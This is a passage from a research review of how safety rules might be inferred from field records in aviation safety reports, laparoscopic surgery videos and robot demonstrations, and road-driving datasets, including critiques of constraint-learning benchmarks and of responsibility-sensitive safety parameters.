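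In this rare case, a written procedure moved towards what people were already doing. Stewart and Matthews do not report that anyone acted on their analysis, so the change is not evidence that mining the records caused it. They also lacked the airline data needed to test whether crossing at a different altitude reduced the number of collision warnings. Air traffic controllers may have been responsible for the practice, so it could be a mistake to analyse it as a rule that pilots followed.

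### Language models and safety reports

Safety reports can supply some of the reasons missing from flight data. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary accounts from pilots, controllers and others, and removes identifying details. People usually write reports because something went wrong, but they often describe how they stopped it from getting worse.

In *An Approach to Identifying Aspects of Positive Pilot Behavior*, Matthews, Barshi and Feldman (2023) tried to find these actions by the emotional tone of the sentences describing them. They took 239,657 reports, used a program trained on Twitter posts to discard negative sentences, and grouped the remaining sentences by meaning. This produced 3,274 groups and left about half the sentences ungrouped. An expert reviewed and summarized a selection of groups, and most of the summaries matched the sentence automatically chosen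 to represent the group.

That check tested whether the groups made sense, not whether the actions improved safety. Tone is a poor guide to whether they did. One group was summarised as adjusting thrust to manage the flight path, but its representative sentence came from a pilot who pulled both thrust reverser triggers after landing because of "muscle memory". This sounds more like a slip than a skilled adjustment.

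A language model can judge the content of a report more directly. Matthews (2025), in *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 254,126 reports from 1988 to 2024. Matthews prompted the model to quote any resilient behaviour and sort it into Hollnagel's four categories, or leave the list blank if it found none. The prompt included two example sentences for each category. Because the model runs on local hardware, an airline could use it on confidential reports without sending them elsewhere.

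The model found 146,517 examples of responding, 101,816 of learning and 48,359 of monitoring, but only 244 of anticipating, or about one for every 1,000 reports. One likely reason is that a crew who sees a problem coming and avoids it has nothing to report. The model may also have missed examples or misclassified them. Matthews does not compare the model's answers with those of human readers, so the counts do not establish how often pilots anticipate problems.

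Some of the results are clearly wrong. When Matthews asked the model to summarise responses to runway incidents, its themes included loss of control and failure to follow controllers' instructions, which are problems rather than responses. Many other themes, such as communicating clearly and following standard procedures, are things pilots are already taught in training. The original quotations may contain more specific techniques, but the summaries contain few unwritten rules.

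MITRE's *Assessing Resilience Human Variability Within Aviation Safety* (2024) outlines a plan in which analysts would examine an individual event using 18 standard questions, then use a language model with access to thousands of safety reports to check whether the same behaviour occurs regularly. Starting from a well-understood event might produce more specific rules.

### Asking about the latest flight and observing crews

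Surveys can cover flights that nobody thought worth reporting. *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, by Billman, Hobbs and colleagues, reports a survey of pilots about the descent and landing on their most recent flight. The respondents were 25 paid participants from NASA's simulator study and 65 check captains, senior pilots who assess others. The response rate was 96 per cent among the simulator participants but only about 22 per cent among the check captains, so the captains who replied may not have been typical.

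Pilots said that about 21 per cent of the flights were not "textbook" and required them to think beyond standard procedures. In one case, a controller told a crew to speed up and descend faster when the aircraft was already stable and set up for landing. The pilot had to partly retract the flaps and turn off the automatic approach mode. Of the survey respondents, 64 per cent had learned something useful by listening to the traffic ahead.

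Asking pilots about their latest flight avoids bias toward memorable ones, but the researchers still doubted that pilots remembered it accurately. They also suspected that some answers repeated ideas from training or described what pilots thought they ought to do. They did not check the answers against flight recordings, and concluded that such surveys may be more useful for starting discussions than for measuring resilience.

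Observers can avoid some of these problems. In the older Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers watch crews on normal flights and concentrate on threats and errors. American Airlines' Learning and Improvement Team instead looks for what pilots do well. A fellow pilot sits behind the crew, writes down the pressures they face and how they respond, and classifies the responses after the flight. American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) covers the second phase of this programme. Billman and colleagues list similar programmes at Japan Airlines, Southwest and Cathay Pacific, and at air traffic services in Britain and Spain.

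An observer on the flight deck can hear the conversation before an action and ask the crew about it soon afterwards. Like the pilots' comments on NASA's simulator replays, the observer's notes could help researchers interpret the recordings. But Matthews points out that observers can cover only a limited number of flights each year and some airlines can't afford an observation programme. Crews may also be more careful than usual when a colleague is watching.

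## Field records from surgery

Surgery has less need for an observer in the room because keyhole operations already produce video. For gallbladder removal, a very common keyhole operation, surgeons also have an accepted written rule about what they must see before they cut, so researchers can ask whether the videos would have revealed it.

### The critical view of safety

The gallbladder stores bile and empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery that runs to the gallbladder. Fat and scar tissue can hide the anatomy, and the surgeon may cut the main duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) point out in *When accuracy hides risk* that most bile duct injuries follow this kind of mistake rather than a slip of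 the hand.

The surgeon Steven Strasberg and his colleagues proposed the critical view of safety in 1995 to prevent this mistake. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should have done three things:

- cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the ducts
- detached the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver
- exposed two, and only two, structures entering the gallbladder.

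Bile duct injuries are rare in gallbladder removal. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, reports major injuries in 0.1 per cent of planned keyhole operations and 0.3 per cent of emergency ones, and injuries of any kind in 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 operations in which the rate fell from 0.69 per cent in 1994–1999 to 0.22 per cent in 2010–2014. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports a rate of 0.72 per cent with a robot and 0.23 per cent without. The rate was about three times as high with a robot among low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike, so differences in measured risk do not explain the gap.

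*The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that surgeons could reach the critical view in 90 to 95 per cent of operations, but that studies of actual practice often find it in only 10 to 15 per cent. The paper also cites evidence that the view, when done properly, prevents more than 97 per cent of major injuries. Some of that benefit may be due to easier cases, since inflammation makes the view harder to reach and injury more likely.

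Surgeons' own notes are a poor guide to whether they reached the critical view of safety (CVS), and recordings are clearly better evidence than asking them. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes a hospital where surgeons recorded reaching the view in 80 per cent of cases, but Xiang and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that surgeons often believe they have reached it when the video shows otherwise. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, likewise name inaccurate operative reports as an obstacle to checking quality.

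### Whether mining would find the rule

A program that searched operating videos for safety rules would probably miss the rule "no clip until the critical view is complete". Alapatt and colleagues released 700 videos for training recognition systems, and Xiang and colleagues count 495 in which a panel of three experts found the view incomplete. A search for a formula that every trace satisfies would therefore reject the rule. Inverse constraint learning would treat clipping without the view as permitted, because most of the surgeons did it. Labelling each operation by its outcome would help little, since only about four in a thousand operations would include an injury.

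The rule matters in the few patients whose anatomy is misleading, so a surgeon can ignore it for years without hurting anyone. An analyst with only the recordings would be more likely to conclude that the step is optional.

The source of the recordings also affects what a program would learn. *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (2024) compares videos from Strasbourg, France, and Sichuan, China. In the training videos, two clear structures were visible in 15.6 per cent of labelled frames from Strasbourg and 2.1 per cent from Sichuan.

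The 1,000 videos collected by Alapatt and colleagues also exclude every operation in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, for example by switching to open surgery. That makes sense for a contest about recognising the view, but it removes the cases in which surgeons recognised danger and acted on it, which are the ones most needed to find unwritten rules about when to stop.

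### Systems that recognise the view

Alapatt and colleagues organised their contest through SAGES, an American society of keyhole and digestive surgeons. The videos came from 54 institutions in 24 countries, and each shows the 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip. To label them, the organisers recruited surgeons, trained them on an agreed protocol and set an exam that required at least 75 per cent agreement with expert ratings. Sixty-seven candidates took the exam, 27 passed and 20 joined the final pool. Each video had three judges from this pool.

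Surgeons had already defined the critical view and decided which frames met it. The 13 competing programs learned to reproduce those judgements, so they encode knowledge that surgeons supplied rather than a rule discovered from behaviour.

The organisers scored the programs by average precision, which is 100 if a program ranks every frame that meets a criterion above every frame that doesn't. The best program averaged 69 across the three criteria, and an existing system averaged 59. The best program scored 85 on the cleared triangle but only 57 on the two structures, the criterion most directly concerned with mistaken identity. *CasCVS-Net* (2026) reports a related difficulty in different videos, which three experts labelled by consensus. The hepatocystic triangle and the surface between gallbladder and liver appeared in only about 40 per cent of test frames, and detection programs located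 them far less reliably than the gallbladder or the instruments.

The best program judged all three criteria correctly in 78 per cent of frames. Alapatt and colleagues describe the leading programs as approaching expert level, but their lower benchmark is an imaginary expert who sides with the minority whenever the three surgeons rating the frames disagree. This expert is right only when the surgeons are unanimous, so its score of 57 per cent is easy to beat. The score also means that the surgeons agreed on every criterion in only 57 per cent of frames.

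Xiang and colleagues studied how such disagreement affects a program that shows the surgeon, just before clipping, whether the view is complete. In 135 of the 495 training videos that the panel rejected, one of the three raters had accepted the view. They set a threshold intended to keep wrong confirmations to 10 per cent of inadequate views on average. In a test on 300 new videos, the program wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21 per cent.

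They also proved that, under their model of how panels vote, better recognition tends to make this problem worse. A program that predicts expert opinion well gives disputed videos higher scores than videos every rater rejected, so the errors it is allowed fall mostly on the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. A stricter threshold, chosen to protect disputed cases, reduced the wrong confirmations to 2 of 39, but it also reduced the share of adequate views that the program confirmed in time from 35 to 10 per cent.

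### Marking safe and dangerous zones

Other programs mark where on the screen it is safe to cut. Amin Madani and colleagues trained the best-known one, GoNoGoNet, to outline a safe "Go" zone and a dangerous "No-Go" zone. They used 2,627 frames from 290 videos of operations by 153 surgeons at 136 institutions in 37 countries. Three surgeons marked the zones and a fourth reviewed them.

The program's Go zone and the experts' Go zone overlapped across 53 per cent of their combined area, and the No-Go zones overlapped across 71 per cent of theirs. The program's accuracy was higher, at 94 and 95 per cent, but most of an image lies outside the Go zone, so a program that marked nothing would also score high on accuracy. A later study by Protserov and colleagues used 314 videos. According to *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, one of its models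 found 82 per cent of the experts' Go zone, but only 48 per cent of the area it marked as safe was inside that zone. The rest was not necessarily dangerous, because some tissue belongs to neither zone.

These zones are expert judgement too, although surgeons may reveal knowledge when they mark an image that they leave out when they explain an operation aloud. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) started from a written rule instead. They trained a program on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone" that they defined from the Tokyo Guidelines, using landmarks on the liver and ducts.

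In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) tested GoNoGoNet's zones on videos of 11 operations that ended in a bile duct injury and 11 that did not. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* that some of the injuries happened inside areas the program had marked as safe. Agreement with experts therefore doesn't guarantee that a zone is safe, and 22 videos are too few to estimate how often the zones are wrong.

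Some evidence suggests that feedback changes what surgeons do. The same systematic review reports a study in which the share of operations reaching the critical view rose from 11 to 78 per cent with AI-assisted coaching, a significant improvement compared with surgeons who studied alone. A randomised trial of GoNoGoNet during operations, *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, began in September 2025 with a planned 70 participants. However, most testing has involved planned operations at single hospitals on gallbladders with little inflammation. *The digital scalpel* (2026) notes that the programs have been tested least on inflamed and scarred gallbladders, which cause most of the injuries.

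### Limits from motion and force

Researchers who study movement have come closer to inferring a limit from behaviour. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, recorded five people using a surgical robot to move small blocks, which simulated removing damaged tissue. The team divided the task into six stages because an open gripper is harmless before it picks up a block but a mistake while it is carrying one. For each stage, they took the highest and lowest instrument positions and gripper angles from ten successful runs and treated anything outside those ranges as unsafe.

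Yasar and colleagues then deliberately broke the limits, which most studies of field records can't do. They altered the recorded commands, replayed them on the robot and used video to detect failures. Opening the gripper too far during one stage dropped the block, and wrong positions made the instrument hit obstacles. They report that there was often enough time to correct a violation before the failure occurred.

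This is direct evidence that the monitored quantities affect safety, but weaker evidence for the exact limits, because the researchers sent the instrument to randomly chosen values instead of testing points just inside and outside each range. The operators were also beginners with 30 minutes' practice, so the ranges may describe the way cautious beginners move blocks. Nobody tested the limits on living tissue.

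Most force limits have come from experiments that damaged tissue. *Can you feel the force just right?* describes a training device that vibrates when a trainee exceeds 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object. Its designers took the figure from tests that pressed on animal tissue until it was damaged. They acknowledge that, according to another study, 2.5 to 5 newtons is more realistic for pig intestine, and that almost no other data exist. *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)* uses a damage threshold of 4 newtons, which trainees often exceeded.

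Recordings of expert surgeons can't easily settle the question. *Surgeons' Perceptions on the Utility of a Conceptual Novel Force Sensor* (2026) cites average forces from 0.04 newtons in eye surgery to 9.79 in urology. The average for general surgery, 4.67 newtons, is above both thresholds, which could mean that the thresholds are too strict for some tissues or that surgeons often damage tissue slightly.

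Force readings also depend on where the sensor is. *A Sensorised Surgical Glove to Analyze Forces During Neurosurgery* used sensors in the glove, which recorded a median of 2.14 newtons for experts dissecting a grape and 7.15 for novices. In one surgeon's calibration, 8.37 newtons at the glove corresponded to 3 at the tissue. At that ratio, the experts would have been pressing on the grape with less than 0.8 newtons, even though their glove reading was close to the 2-newton limit.

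For surgical robots, engineers can set forbidden regions directly from anatomy. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) describes a controller that chooses the robot's next small movement Δx to

minimise ‖Δx − Δx_d‖, subject to d + Δd ≥ 0.

Here Δx_d is the movement the surgeon commands, d is the instrument's distance from a virtual wall and Δd is the change in that distance. The robot follows the commanded movement as closely as it can without crossing the wall, so the instrument can still slide along it. The wall's position comes from a model of the patient's anatomy and requires no demonstration.

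Some models use surgical recordings to assess skill. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* describes a program that separated good from poor surgical skill in gallbladder videos with 87 per cent accuracy. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2026) found 13 studies of AI-based assessment, in which the AI systems recognised stages of the operation, classified skill or checked the critical view. A skill score may help a trainer decide who needs practice, but it doesn't specify what a surgeon must never do.

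### Robots trained on demonstrations

Surgical robots can now copy substantial parts of an operation. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do the clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal, and it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be about 30 per cent. The gallbladders were outside the body, so there was no breathing or bleeding. The robot also did not do the earlier dissection that produces the critical view.

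The system described in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* has two parts. One takes recent camera images and outputs an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder, and the other turns the instruction into movement. The system was trained on data from about 17 hours of work on 34 pig organs.

Ordinary demonstrations, like the recordings behind the early flight and crane clones, contain too few recoveries from mistakes. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), describes how demonstrators added more by deliberately putting the robot into a failure state, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then showing it how to recover. During training, a marker distinguished these recovery examples from normal ones. In use, the first part of the system determines whether a correction is needed and, if so, issues an instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me".

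ZME Science reported that the robot needed these corrections about six times per procedure. In one case it aimed a clip at both tubes at once, then moved to clip only one. On test data, the system correctly identified whether a correction was needed 95 per cent of the time and chose the right correction from 18 options 70 per cent of the time.

Recovery examples are a practical way to make up for the shortage of emergencies in routine records, but someone has to think of each failure to stage it, so the examples depend on the demonstrators' judgement of what might go wrong. They also teach the robot to recover without giving it any explicit safety limit. *SSP* (2026) similarly criticises learned surgical controllers, including this one, for often lacking explicit safety constraints.

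In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. A robot trained on these recordings completed the operation on three of four other live rabbits, with the surgeon telling it when to move to the next stage.

Before the live tests, the team compared 31 designs in a simulator. The designs that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements tended to be less safe when they controlled the simulated robot. Sensor delays also affected performance. One early sensor reported the instrument's depth about a third of a second late. The simulated robot lifted the appendix in 81 per cent of trials when the researchers corrected each sensor's delay, and in 19 per cent when they did not.

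Engineers wrote the conditions for switching on the electric current that cuts tissue, rather than relying on imitation. The robot could switch the current on only if the controller's signal passed a threshold, the request came twice in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed and a human operator allowed it. The researchers also chose to count displacement of more than 10 millimetres where the instrument enters the body as a safety failure in the simulator.

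*SurgVIL* (2026) trains surgical robots on existing videos, which could provide far more demonstrations than any laboratory can record. Yee and colleagues put the position error of such video-based methods at 6 to 12 millimetres. That may be accurate enough for learning the general course of a movement, but it is too coarse to show how close a surgeon came to a duct only a few millimetres wide.

### Operating-room recorders

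Some hospitals record the operating room as well as the inside of the patient. The Operating Room Black Box, named after the flight recorder, captures synchronised video, sound, patient data and conditions in the room. Expert raters and software then analyse the recordings, as *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* explains.

These recordings show that departures from ideal practice are routine. *The OR black box in urology* (2026) cites a median of 20 errors per operation in the first year of one programme. *Smart Operating Room in Digestive Surgery* describes studies in which door openings, alarms, faulty equipment and irrelevant conversation were extremely common. The figures depend heavily on definitions. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* combined results from several studies and found that rates of distraction varied widely, partly because researchers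 defined distraction differently.

Raters in these studies counted departures from what they considered correct as errors, so the count is another form of expert judgement. Most of the errors cannot have caused serious harm, or far more patients would be injured. An analyst could not tell from the count which of the 20 errors mattered, the same problem Ashraf and colleagues had with the skipped steps on the oil platform.

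The recorders capture events that other sources miss. Staff often leave errors and near misses undocumented because they correct them before the patient is harmed, according to *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays*. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (2026) adds that a culture of secrecy discourages staff from reporting, and that early adopters of the recorders have seen fewer errors and distractions.

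A recording of an error and the surgeon's correction is a recovery example like those the Johns Hopkins team had to stage, except that the problem is real and nobody had to imagine it beforehand. To train a robot, researchers would also need data on the instruments' movements, which the room recorders do not normally capture. To write a safety rule, they could start by showing the surgeon the clip and asking what would have happened without the correction.

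## Field records from road driving

Most road recordings do not identify the driver, so researchers cannot ask her why she braked, as they can ask a surgeon to explain a clip of her own mistake. But the recordings cover thousands of drivers, and driving already has written numerical limits. Researchers can compare the limit a program infers with the posted limit, and measure how often drivers ignore the posted one.

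### What the recordings contain

Much of the work on constraints uses highD, a set of vehicle tracks recorded by drones above German motorways. A related set, exiD, covers motorway scenes with more interaction, such as lane changes. Other recordings come from equipment in the cars. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, linked cars to communication units at intersections, so its records include the state of the traffic lights. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from a self-driving car company, has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six American cities, with maps that give speed limits.

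None of these tracks shows what the driver intended or was paying attention to. In *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019) studied 556 drives through one Ann Arbor intersection. Because they couldn't observe attention, they assumed that a driver had noticed a yellow light once it had been on for half a second.

The tracks can also be wrong. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) found that detection errors made some vehicles overlap in the Waymo data. A program searching for the shortest safe gap could use these overlaps and return a gap of zero.

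### A benchmark with the limits built in

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a highway test that later studies of inverse constraint learning have reused. The test divides the highD recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each, a program drives one car through the recorded traffic and must learn a hidden limit from demonstrations. One version of the test limits the car's speed to 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and the other requires at least 20 metres between cars.

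Liu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a simulated driver that knew the 40-metre-per-second speed limit, and kept only the runs in which it obeyed. They pointed out that nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers obey, so with human demonstrations there would be no right answer to compare with. The real recordings supplied the surrounding traffic and the starting speeds. An algorithm that recovers the limit has therefore found a number the researchers set, and its success does not show whether human drivers follow such a rule.

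Readers of later papers could easily miss this. For example, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prepared their data the same way, but describe the demonstrations as human drivers' trajectories.

The benchmark compares four methods by how often the resulting car broke the hidden limit during a test run, and by the reward it earned in runs without a violation:

| Method | Runs over the speed limit | Runs too close | Reward, speed test | Reward, distance test |
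|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a penalty | 14% | 19% | −19.3 | −17.0 |
| Classifier | 33% | 33% | −0.3 | 3.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 31% | 41% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 4.6 |

The method with the fewest violations produced a car that drove badly and often left the road. Liu and colleagues' method, which estimates a range of possible constraints instead of a single one, offered a better balance, but its car still broke the limit in a quarter to a third of runs. In the distance test, it earned significantly more reward than the classifier, but the difference in their violation rates was not statistically significant. None of the methods reliably prevented collisions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports beating earlier methods by a large margin on the same two limits, and Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues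 also report better results.

The limits are also far from realistic. Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but in many scenarios the recorded car was already going faster at the start, so every run of those scenarios would have counted as a violation. They also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even the simulated driver that knew the rule kept driving off the road to maintain them. At highD's average speed of about 30 metres per second, the benchmark's 20-metre gap is about two-thirds of a second, while the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car ahead requires about 60 metres.

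### Limits learned from real drivers

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, used about 100 trajectories of real drivers from one highD scenario. They gave their program the goal of reaching the end of the road without a collision, and it had to learn which combinations of speed and distance to the car ahead were forbidden.

At 72 km/h, the method learned a minimum distance of roughly 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the two cars, or three to four seconds of travel. Close to 144 km/h, the minimum was 125 to 150 metres, while two earlier methods gave 160 to 180 metres. Nobody knew the true limit, so the researchers judged each result by how many of the drivers' own speeds and gaps it prohibited, and their method's result prohibited the fewest.

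Drivers may not actually follow this rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) cites a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 72 km/h that is 36 metres, about half the gap the program learned. The drivers in this scenario may simply have had plenty of room, in which case the learned gap reflects light traffic rather than a safety limit.

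Gaurav and colleagues also studied about 1,000 lane changes from exiD, chosen so that no other vehicles were nearby. Their program learned that a car far from its target lane should move towards it, and that a car close to that lane may move either way. This is a sensible description of a lane change, but the program could not learn the main safety rule, which is to leave enough room for other vehicles, from records with no other vehicles nearby.

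### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Sohani and colleagues wrote templates in signal temporal logic and used the Ann Arbor drives to fill in the numbers. For "the speed is always below v", the lowest value of v that fitted all the drives was 25.5 metres per second, or 92 km/h, where the posted limit was 56 km/h. The researchers distinguish traffic rules, which drivers can be fined for breaking, from traffic norms, which are what drivers commonly do, and they count travelling with the flow as a norm. But the 92 km/h figure depends on the fastest drive, so a single reckless driver could have produced it.

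One of their rules for red lights requires a car within 19.5 metres of the intersection to be travelling below 10 metres per second if the light has been red for more than 7.5 seconds. A careful driver would satisfy this easily, since stopping from that speed in that distance takes only moderate braking. But on its own, the rule would also allow a car to drive through the red light at 9 metres per second.

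The team intended these formulas to help predict what the car ahead might do, not to serve as safety limits. They simulated drives that broke the formulas and trained a classifier to tell these "non-human" drives from real ones. The classifier was over 99 per cent accurate, but the researchers suspected this was because the simulated drives were too easy to recognise. Some switched from hard braking to strong acceleration within half a second.

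Other researchers start from the law. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic. They wrote each rule as "always, if this condition holds, do that" and put the exceptions into the condition. For example, a driver must not pass on the right except in dense traffic, in an acceleration lane, or in a few other cases. Tests on recorded traffic helped them find errors in their definitions, so operator records can be useful even when the rules come from elsewhere.

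The law also leaves gaps that records might fill. It does not define dense traffic by a number an automated car can use, so an analyst could look in the records for the density at which drivers start passing on the right. Records would be less helpful where the law contradicts itself. Esterle and colleagues note that traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but drivers must also let others merge in turn when a lane ends, and the regulations do not make the second rule an exception to the first.

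A formula can also allow for imperfect driving without raising the limit. In *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic*, Nour and Zaki (2021) wrote a rule that a car exceeding the speed limit by more than a set margin must return to the limit within a set time. They tested it only on simulated traffic. A template like this could separate drivers in the Ann Arbor drives who briefly went too fast from those who kept speeding.

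### How far drivers bend the rules

Bogdoll and colleagues scored how closely the vehicles in the Waymo data followed two rules. For the American advice to stay three seconds behind the car ahead, the score was the vehicle's gap divided by the three-second distance. For the speed limit, the score was the limit divided by the vehicle's speed. In both cases 1 meant full compliance.

The average score for distance was 0.867. Just over half of drivers followed the rule strictly, and almost 80 per cent scored at least 0.75, equivalent to a gap of 2.25 seconds. These figures probably make drivers look more careful than they are, because a driver with no vehicle close ahead automatically scored 1.

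Drivers kept to the speed limit more closely, with an average score of 0.967. Few scores fell below 0.75, which means driving 33 per cent over the limit by the formula Bogdoll and colleagues use. They conclude from these scores, however, that drivers rarely go more than 25 per cent over.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe driving that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For one car following another, it requires a gap of at least

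d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at its hardest rate, b_max, while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at the gentler rate b_min. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Physics gives the form of the equation, but people have to choose the numbers. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software version of RSS, takes its braking rates from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses a different set. With both cars at 100 km/h, the choices lead to very different gaps:

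| Values | ρ | a | b_min | b_max | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, automated car | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 104 m |
| Intel, human driver | 2 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 166 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |

The last gap is close to the 50 metres of the German rule of thumb because the researchers chose b_min to match it. This choice builds the existing custom into the formula, so the value is not independent evidence that the custom is safe.

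A driver who follows the custom exactly would break both of Intel's distances all the time. In Bogdoll and colleagues' analysis of the Waymo city data, somewhat under half of the drivers came closer than three seconds, which is 42 metres at 50 km/h. Intel's RSS values for an automated car require 41 metres at that speed, so a similar share would probably break that distance.

Intel acknowledges that a large difference between the two braking rates makes a car too defensive for dense traffic. It also had to compromise on sideways movement, because two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes may each be only half a metre from the lane line. If the formula assumed equal sideways acceleration and braking, both rates would have to be below 0.1 m/s² for the cars to pass each other, and a lane change would take almost eight seconds. Intel therefore assumed that cars brake sideways four times as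 hard as they accelerate sideways.

### Fitting the formula to drivers

Values for the RSS parameters can also come from recordings. *AV Safety Metrics* (Elli, 2021) reports a calibration by Intel on three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. The analysts classed each case of one car following another as safety-critical if a car braked at 4 m/s² or harder, and as safe otherwise. Only 0.15 per cent were critical. A program then searched for the response time, acceleration and braking rates that brought the RSS distance closest to the gaps drivers actually left. When fitting to the safe events, it also had to keep the RSS distance at least as long as the gaps in critical events.

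The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds, close to Intel's assumption of 2 seconds for a human driver. The analysts used 0.5 seconds instead for an automated car. The published version, *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021), presents the method's limited reliance on crashes and other critical events as an advantage.

The response time of 1.92 seconds, however, is the value that fits best with the other three, not a measured delay between a brake light coming on and the driver braking. A longer response time can offset harder braking. At 100 km/h, if the rear car does not accelerate, a response time of 1 second with braking at 4 m/s² requires a gap of 76 metres, as does a response time of about 2.2 seconds with braking at 6 m/s². Data from a range of speeds can help separate the two, but the estimate may be uncertain on a freeway where most cars travel at similar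 speeds.

Matching the formula to average gaps also builds in the habits of people who follow too closely. If the program only minimised the difference, the RSS distance would fall in the middle of the gaps seen in ordinary driving, with many shorter and many longer. The extra condition about critical events guards against this, but it depends on a tiny share of the data.

*SafeCast* (2025) estimates the acceleration and braking limits in RSS from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles, as part of a system that predicts where they will go. The estimates are meant to reflect the weather, the road and driving styles, and to avoid excessive caution. But drivers seldom brake as hard as they can. If the recent data showed no braking above 4 m/s², and a program took that as the front car's limit, Intel's gap for an automated car at 100 km/h would shrink from 104 metres to 55, even though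 the car ahead could still brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency.

Some evidence suggests that RSS improves on human driving even after researchers relax it. Hassanin, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios*, took 6,146 scenarios, 223 of them safety-critical, from recordings of everyday driving in Shanghai. They shortened the RSS distance and built it into two automatic controllers. RSS reduced the severity of 88 per cent of the critical events. The average shortest time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if neither car changed speed, rose from about 1.6 seconds with human drivers to 3.4 seconds with one controller and 4.1 with the other. A later version of the study, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), also describes the original formula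 as overly conservative. Some of the improvement probably comes from the controllers' constant monitoring of the road, which would help with almost any distance rule.

### Law or common practice

Researchers disagree about whether an automated car should follow the law or drive as people do. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that slight rule-bending is socially accepted and keeps traffic moving, so a car that ignores it can disturb the flow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar argument about RSS. Human drivers assume that the car ahead will not brake as hard as a racing car, and an automated car that prepared for such braking would have to leave enough distance for it behind every car. The paper therefore proposes setting the RSS parameters to match what society expects where the car drives.

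This argument is somewhat persuasive, because other drivers may cut into a 104-metre gap, and the automated car would have to slow down again each time. Bogdoll and colleagues measured how much drivers deviate from the rules, but they did not test whether this helped traffic or caused crashes.

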